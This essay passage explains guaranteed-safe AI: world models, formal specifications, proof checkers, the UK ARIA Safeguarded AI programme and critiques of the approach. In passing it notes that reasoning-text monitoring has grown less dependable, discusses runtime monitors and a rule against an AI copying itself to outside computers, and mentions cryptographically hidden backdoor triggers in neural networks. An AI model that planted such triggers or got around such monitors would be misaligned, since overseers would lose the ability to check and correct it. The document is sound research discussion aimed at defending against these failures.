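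The translator counts as faithful if its answer matches the solver's, however the solver reached it. This may be enough for the airport's planner. If the translator supplies a valid argument that two aircraft won't meet, the planner can use the schedule without knowing how the solver found it. But an investigator who wants to know why the solver keeps sending aircraft past the icy turn-off needs a record of the solver's actual reasoning. Developers also use models' reasoning text to monitor them, and in 2026 they reported that it had become less dependable for this purpose.

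### Using both kinds of output

A system can use readable messages, internal vectors or both, depending on what receives the output. In December 2025, Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, described a driving system whose components pass learned vectors alongside structured outputs such as objects and road elements.

In a design of this kind, a learned planner can use details that the structured outputs leave out, such as how a pedestrian leans before stepping off the kerb. A hand-written check can use the list of objects to reject any path that passes too close to a listed pedestrian, and an investigator can replay the same list after a collision. If engineers retrain the vectors, the check and the replay tool will still work as long as the list keeps its meaning.

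The list protects people only if it is complete and accurate. If the vectors contain signs of a cyclist behind a van but the list omits the cyclist, the car may slow down for a reason that isn't in the log. Slowing down is harmless in itself, but the planner may miss the same signs another time, and the check can't reject a path that endangers a cyclist who isn't on the list.

Engineers can measure how much the planner depends on information outside the list by replaying recorded journeys in simulation, holding the list constant, and replacing the vectors with those from another scene that has the same listed objects. If the planned path hardly changes, the list contains nearly everything the planner was using. If it changes a lot, the planner is relying on information that is unavailable to the safety check and to investigators, and the recordings with the largest changes are the best place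 to look for missing fields.

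## What people must still be able to read

If a program rejects every path that passes too close to a pedestrian on its list, people have less need to understand the learned planner that proposes the paths. But someone still has to choose the minimum distance and decide whether a child on a scooter counts as a pedestrian. As machines take over more of the checking, it matters less that people can read parts like the planner and more that they can read the rules and definitions used in the checks.

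### What a checker can settle

A verifier can back up its conclusion with a certificate, a record of a proof that a small trusted program can check. Checking a certificate is often much easier than finding it. Take the one-dimensional runway with a perfect network, so that each step halves the aircraft's offset: x′ = 0.5x. To prove that the aircraft approaches the centre line, a program can propose the function

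V(x) = x²

which is zero on the line and positive everywhere else. After one step its value is 0.25x², so it keeps falling by three quarters and the offset shrinks towards zero. Engineers call this a Lyapunov function. Finding one for a power grid may take a huge search, but the checker only has to confirm that the proposed function has the required properties.

People don't have to read the proof if a program checks it, just as nobody reads the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples. They do have to trust the checker, but it can be short enough for a person to read. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that people can write one in a few hundred lines of code.

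A checker can't determine whether the specification expresses what people want. An aircraft that starts on the centre line and never moves provably satisfies "stay within 1.5 metres of the line". The checker also can't determine whether the world model matches the real runway. If the equations of motion leave out ice, an aircraft with a valid proof can still slide onto the grass. So it seems people have to read the specification, the world model and the checker, and perhaps nothing else. Ammann takes much the same view in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan for a British research programme. As machines do more of the proving, she writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

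### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues turned this argument into a general design for safe AI. Their system has a world model that describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification of the acceptable effects, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier's guarantee may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The AI can stay a black box because the verifier has to approve what it does.

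Having people read the world model instead of the AI helps only if the world model is easier to read. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of chess, whose rules are much simpler than any program that plays it well. They say that whether the same is true in other fields is an empirical question.

They also grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are the levels for the world model:

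| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data and the code |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models from science |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models that a proof shows to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
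| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |

The scale for specifications runs from 0, meaning no specification, to 7, which covers everything people might want in every context. At level 1, a pool of human judges evaluates the system. At level 3, people write formal specifications for a few properties that are fairly easy to express. Level 4 uses logic but relies on neural networks to recognise some of the concepts, which brings back the problem of misleading symbols. At level 5, an AI assembles the specification from parts that people have audited.

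For verifiers, the scale starts with no quantitative guarantee and rises through increasingly thorough testing. At level 8, testing has a known limit on how much remains uncovered after a given time. Level 9 gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need level 8 or higher. They add that level 9 is enough for a formal proof, since people can read the proof checker instead of the proof.

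Higher safety levels on these scales therefore don't always require more human reading. An expert audit defines level 3 for world models, but at level 4 a proof replaces much of that audit. Dalrymple and colleagues assign the audit of the world model to specialists in its subject, and want the relevant parts open to inspection or monitoring while the system runs. Regulators and outside observers should be able to examine the specification and challenge the assumptions. Ideally, the public would decide together how much risk is acceptable.

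An accurate model of a person would probably be as hard to understand as the person. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the verifier a set of things people might do, without predicting which they will do. Suppose one car follows another at 20 metres per second. The model assumes only that the driver ahead may brake at any moment, at up to 8 metres per second squared. The car ahead can then stop in 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres. The car behind reacts after a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs 20 + 20² / (2 × 6), or about 53.3 metres. A gap of 29 metres is therefore enough, unless the driver ahead brakes harder than the model assumes. A person can read the braking assumption in one line and compare it with braking tests. But the car has to leave the same gap behind drivers who would never brake so hard.

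### The British programme in 2026

The largest practical questions about this design are cost and scale. The UK's Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on them since mid-2024 through its *Safeguarded AI* programme, which is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's page for it lists a budget of £59 million. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, is now its technical adviser, and Ammann has succeeded him as director.

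The original plan for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". In an interview published as ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and that he now thought they would soon do the modelling and proving without a team to develop specialised models. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme and moved its £18 million to open-source tools. It later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the first priority. Another reason, according to Ammann, is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

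By May 2026 ARIA had committed all the money for tools. A call for applications due by 1 July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall for links between sites such as power stations and water systems. HACMS, a programme of the US agency DARPA, is a precedent. Its verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

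In cybersecurity, the world model can also be fairly short. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a verified translation from one programming language to another, it consists of the permitted inputs and a list of what an attacker can and can't do, which an expert can read. The change of direction therefore moves the programme towards problems where human auditing is most practical, and success there would be weaker evidence about energy grids or clinical trials.

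Ammann treats auditing as a research problem. She wants tools that find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that a few people can supervise many more AI agents. These tools are still aims of the programme, and its success depends on them as much as on faster proofs.

### World models made of symbols

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several ways to get a readable world model, such as having language models write it as a program. Thane Ruthenis, an AI safety researcher, proposes another in *Research Agenda* (2025). In an earlier essay, *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, he argued that an AI's world model would tend to form a separate module made of concepts people recognise. He now wants to build such a model without an agent attached, by compressing a large and varied collection of data into symbols. He expects reading the result to be like getting to know a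 vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

Ruthenis is optimistic mainly because people can already read one kind of world model, their own. Human working memory is small, yet people reason about economies and bodies by dividing them into parts, understanding each part, and then understanding the whole in terms of its parts. He concludes that the world must have a structure that allows this, and that a good model of it can have the same structure.

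Ruthenis also argues that compression would find this structure. If a dataset describes a thousand cars braking, the shortest account gives the law of braking once and then lists only what differs between cars. To keep the account readable, he would measure its length in a language people know, such as Python. A compressor might do better with some unfamiliar notation, but it would have to define that notation in Python, which would add to the length. A neural network would be a long definition because it has to list every parameter. He therefore expects the shortest definitions to form a chain of short steps that a person could follow from Python to the new notation.

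The argument is weakest where it infers that a short program will be readable. In code golf, programmers compete to write the shortest possible program, and the resulting code is notoriously hard to follow. Ruthenis expects some of this difficulty and hopes that practical adjustments will reduce it, but those adjustments would have to reward something other than shortness. His example of human minds is also less helpful than it looks, since he grants that parts of a human world model may be accessible only to intuition.

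The proposal is at an early stage. Ruthenis considers the theory well developed for learning one abstraction from many samples of the same structure, but he has only preliminary ideas for how a program could divide raw data into such samples. One commenter, who works on learning programs from data, thought the plan would need a revolution in that field and was very unlikely to achieve all its aims.

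### How much the model has to contain

Another commenter on Ruthenis's post cited a 2006 theorem by Shane Legg, which shows that more powerful predictors have to be more complex. A world model good enough to matter may therefore be too large for anyone to audit. Ruthenis replied that Wikipedia is also too complex for one person to hold in mind, but people can use it because they retrieve only the part they need. Tan Zhi-Xuan, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, had earlier given large engineered simulators as examples of models that many people understand in parts.

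These examples show that people can use and maintain a huge model. Auditing one is harder, because someone who looks up a fact needs only one article to be right, while a safety proof can fail because of an error in any part of the model it relies on. At 200 lines an hour, reading a model of 10 million lines would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work. A team of 100 could finish in a few months, but each member would know only a small part. A model with 1,000 modules also has 499,500 pairs of modules that might interact badly. Contracts between modules reduce this work. So does a checker that records which assumptions a proof uses, because auditors can then ignore the rest.

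In an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, a critic raised a different objection. He thought a world model as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would be no use for safety even if it were somehow made interpretable, since a world model has to predict the consequences of an AI's actions about as well as the AI can. Suppose the AI writes software and the specification forbids hidden security holes. If the world model can't tell safe code from code with an undiscovered hole, the verifier has to reject all of it. A model that can tell the difference is probably nearly as capable as the AI, and the critic expected that building one in readable form would be unworkable even with vast amounts of AI labour.

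A defender of the approach answered that the model has to predict only the quantities the specification mentions, for the actions the AI might take. Engineers prove that a bridge can survive an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the earth's climate, and cryptographers prove that a protocol is secure, under stated assumptions, without modelling its users. A rule that an AI must never copy itself to an outside computer might also need only a modest model. A safety proof usually needs detailed information about a narrow subject, unlike the broad but shallow coverage GPT-3 offered.

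The critic pointed out that conventional tools already handle bridges and protocols, and that in harder cases almost anything can affect the quantity in question. The defender's answer works best when the specification limits which factors matter. A bridge's designers choose how strong an earthquake it must withstand, so nobody has to predict one. "Never give harmful advice" sets no such limit, because the harm depends on who receives the advice and what they do with it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a robust version of that rule would require a very detailed world model.

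Skalse, one of the paper's two lead authors, has written that a competitive system would probably need some uninterpretable components, at least in some fields, because a readable program for the task may not exist or may be too hard to find even with powerful AI. He thinks some black-box parts may be acceptable, depending on how they are used.

### Effects that resist formal description

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that anyone will soon have the models these proofs need. His first example is the software of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the code was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the craft would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed roughly 20% of the risk to software. By that estimate, perfect software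 would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson considers a proof that a machine for making DNA will never produce anything harmful. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The starting data are also missing. Researchers who mapped about a millionth of a human brain collected 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares the demand for such biological models to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Social effects are also hard to define. A genuine photograph can mislead people out of context, so even a perfect physical model wouldn't identify misinformation.

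One commenter called Dickson's DNA example a straw man, because the proposal was to prove that a machine can't make certain known pathogens. That proof needs only a list of forbidden sequences and a rule for comparing them, and a biologist can read both. Dickson's objection is weak against this narrow proposal, but the proposal offers no protection against a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list. The objection is strong against a broader system that Dalrymple and colleagues also propose, which would bound the risk of any given sequence using a model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

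Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also want the guarantee to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the risk builds up as the system runs. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, a proof that the system is safe in the model guarantees only about a 37% chance that it is safe in reality. To guarantee 99.9% over the same period, ε has to be about one in a million. Once model error is included, a valid proof can therefore have little practical value unless the system runs for short periods or the model is extremely accurate.

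### Reading, testing and tracing

People can gain confidence in a world model by reading it, testing its predictions against data, or auditing how its makers built it. Suppose a model predicts a taxiing aircraft's position almost perfectly in 3,000 trials. A reader notices that the model's equations contain no term for tyre grip. According to the records, every trial took place on a dry runway, so the tests could not have exposed the omission. Someone still has to measure the grip of a wet tyre, because neither the reader nor the records can supply it.

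Testing a model can replace much of the reading when the conditions of use resemble those of the tests and some errors are tolerable. It works on models of any form and size. But showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million independent trials without an error. Conditions may also change after testing. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which would make the cars' earlier safety record a less reliable guide.

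A monitor can keep testing the model while the system runs by comparing each prediction with what happens, and it can hand control to a backup when the two disagree. This doesn't require a person to read the model, but it detects an error only after a prediction has failed. The backup must also be safe by itself, since nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car.

Some faults are hard to find by either reading or testing. Someone who trains a neural network can plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect for anyone who doesn't already know it. Records of who trained the network, and with what code and data, may show that someone had an opportunity to tamper with it, even when the finished parameters don't. But good records don't make a model accurate, since a team can carefully document every step of building a model that wrongly leaves out ice.

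An audit of this kind also has to check that the machine in use is the one the proof describes, a step missing from the original argument. Dickson points out that the machine's owner can't easily tell. A program can compare an installed software file with the verified one, but checking hardware may require someone to inspect the chips, and users of an online service can't see what the provider is running. Ammann lists this check as an open problem for proofs that pass between organisations, with cryptographic proofs and secure hardware as possible starting points.

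Specifications need a different test, since no measurement of the world shows what people want. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI could search for cases that meet one candidate specification but not another. For example, one might require only that the aircraft stay near the centre line, and another that it also reach the gate within ten minutes. A program would soon find the case of an aircraft that never moves, which meets only the first. Operators can judge that case without reading any temporal logic, though they will still miss a mistake that none of the cases exposes.
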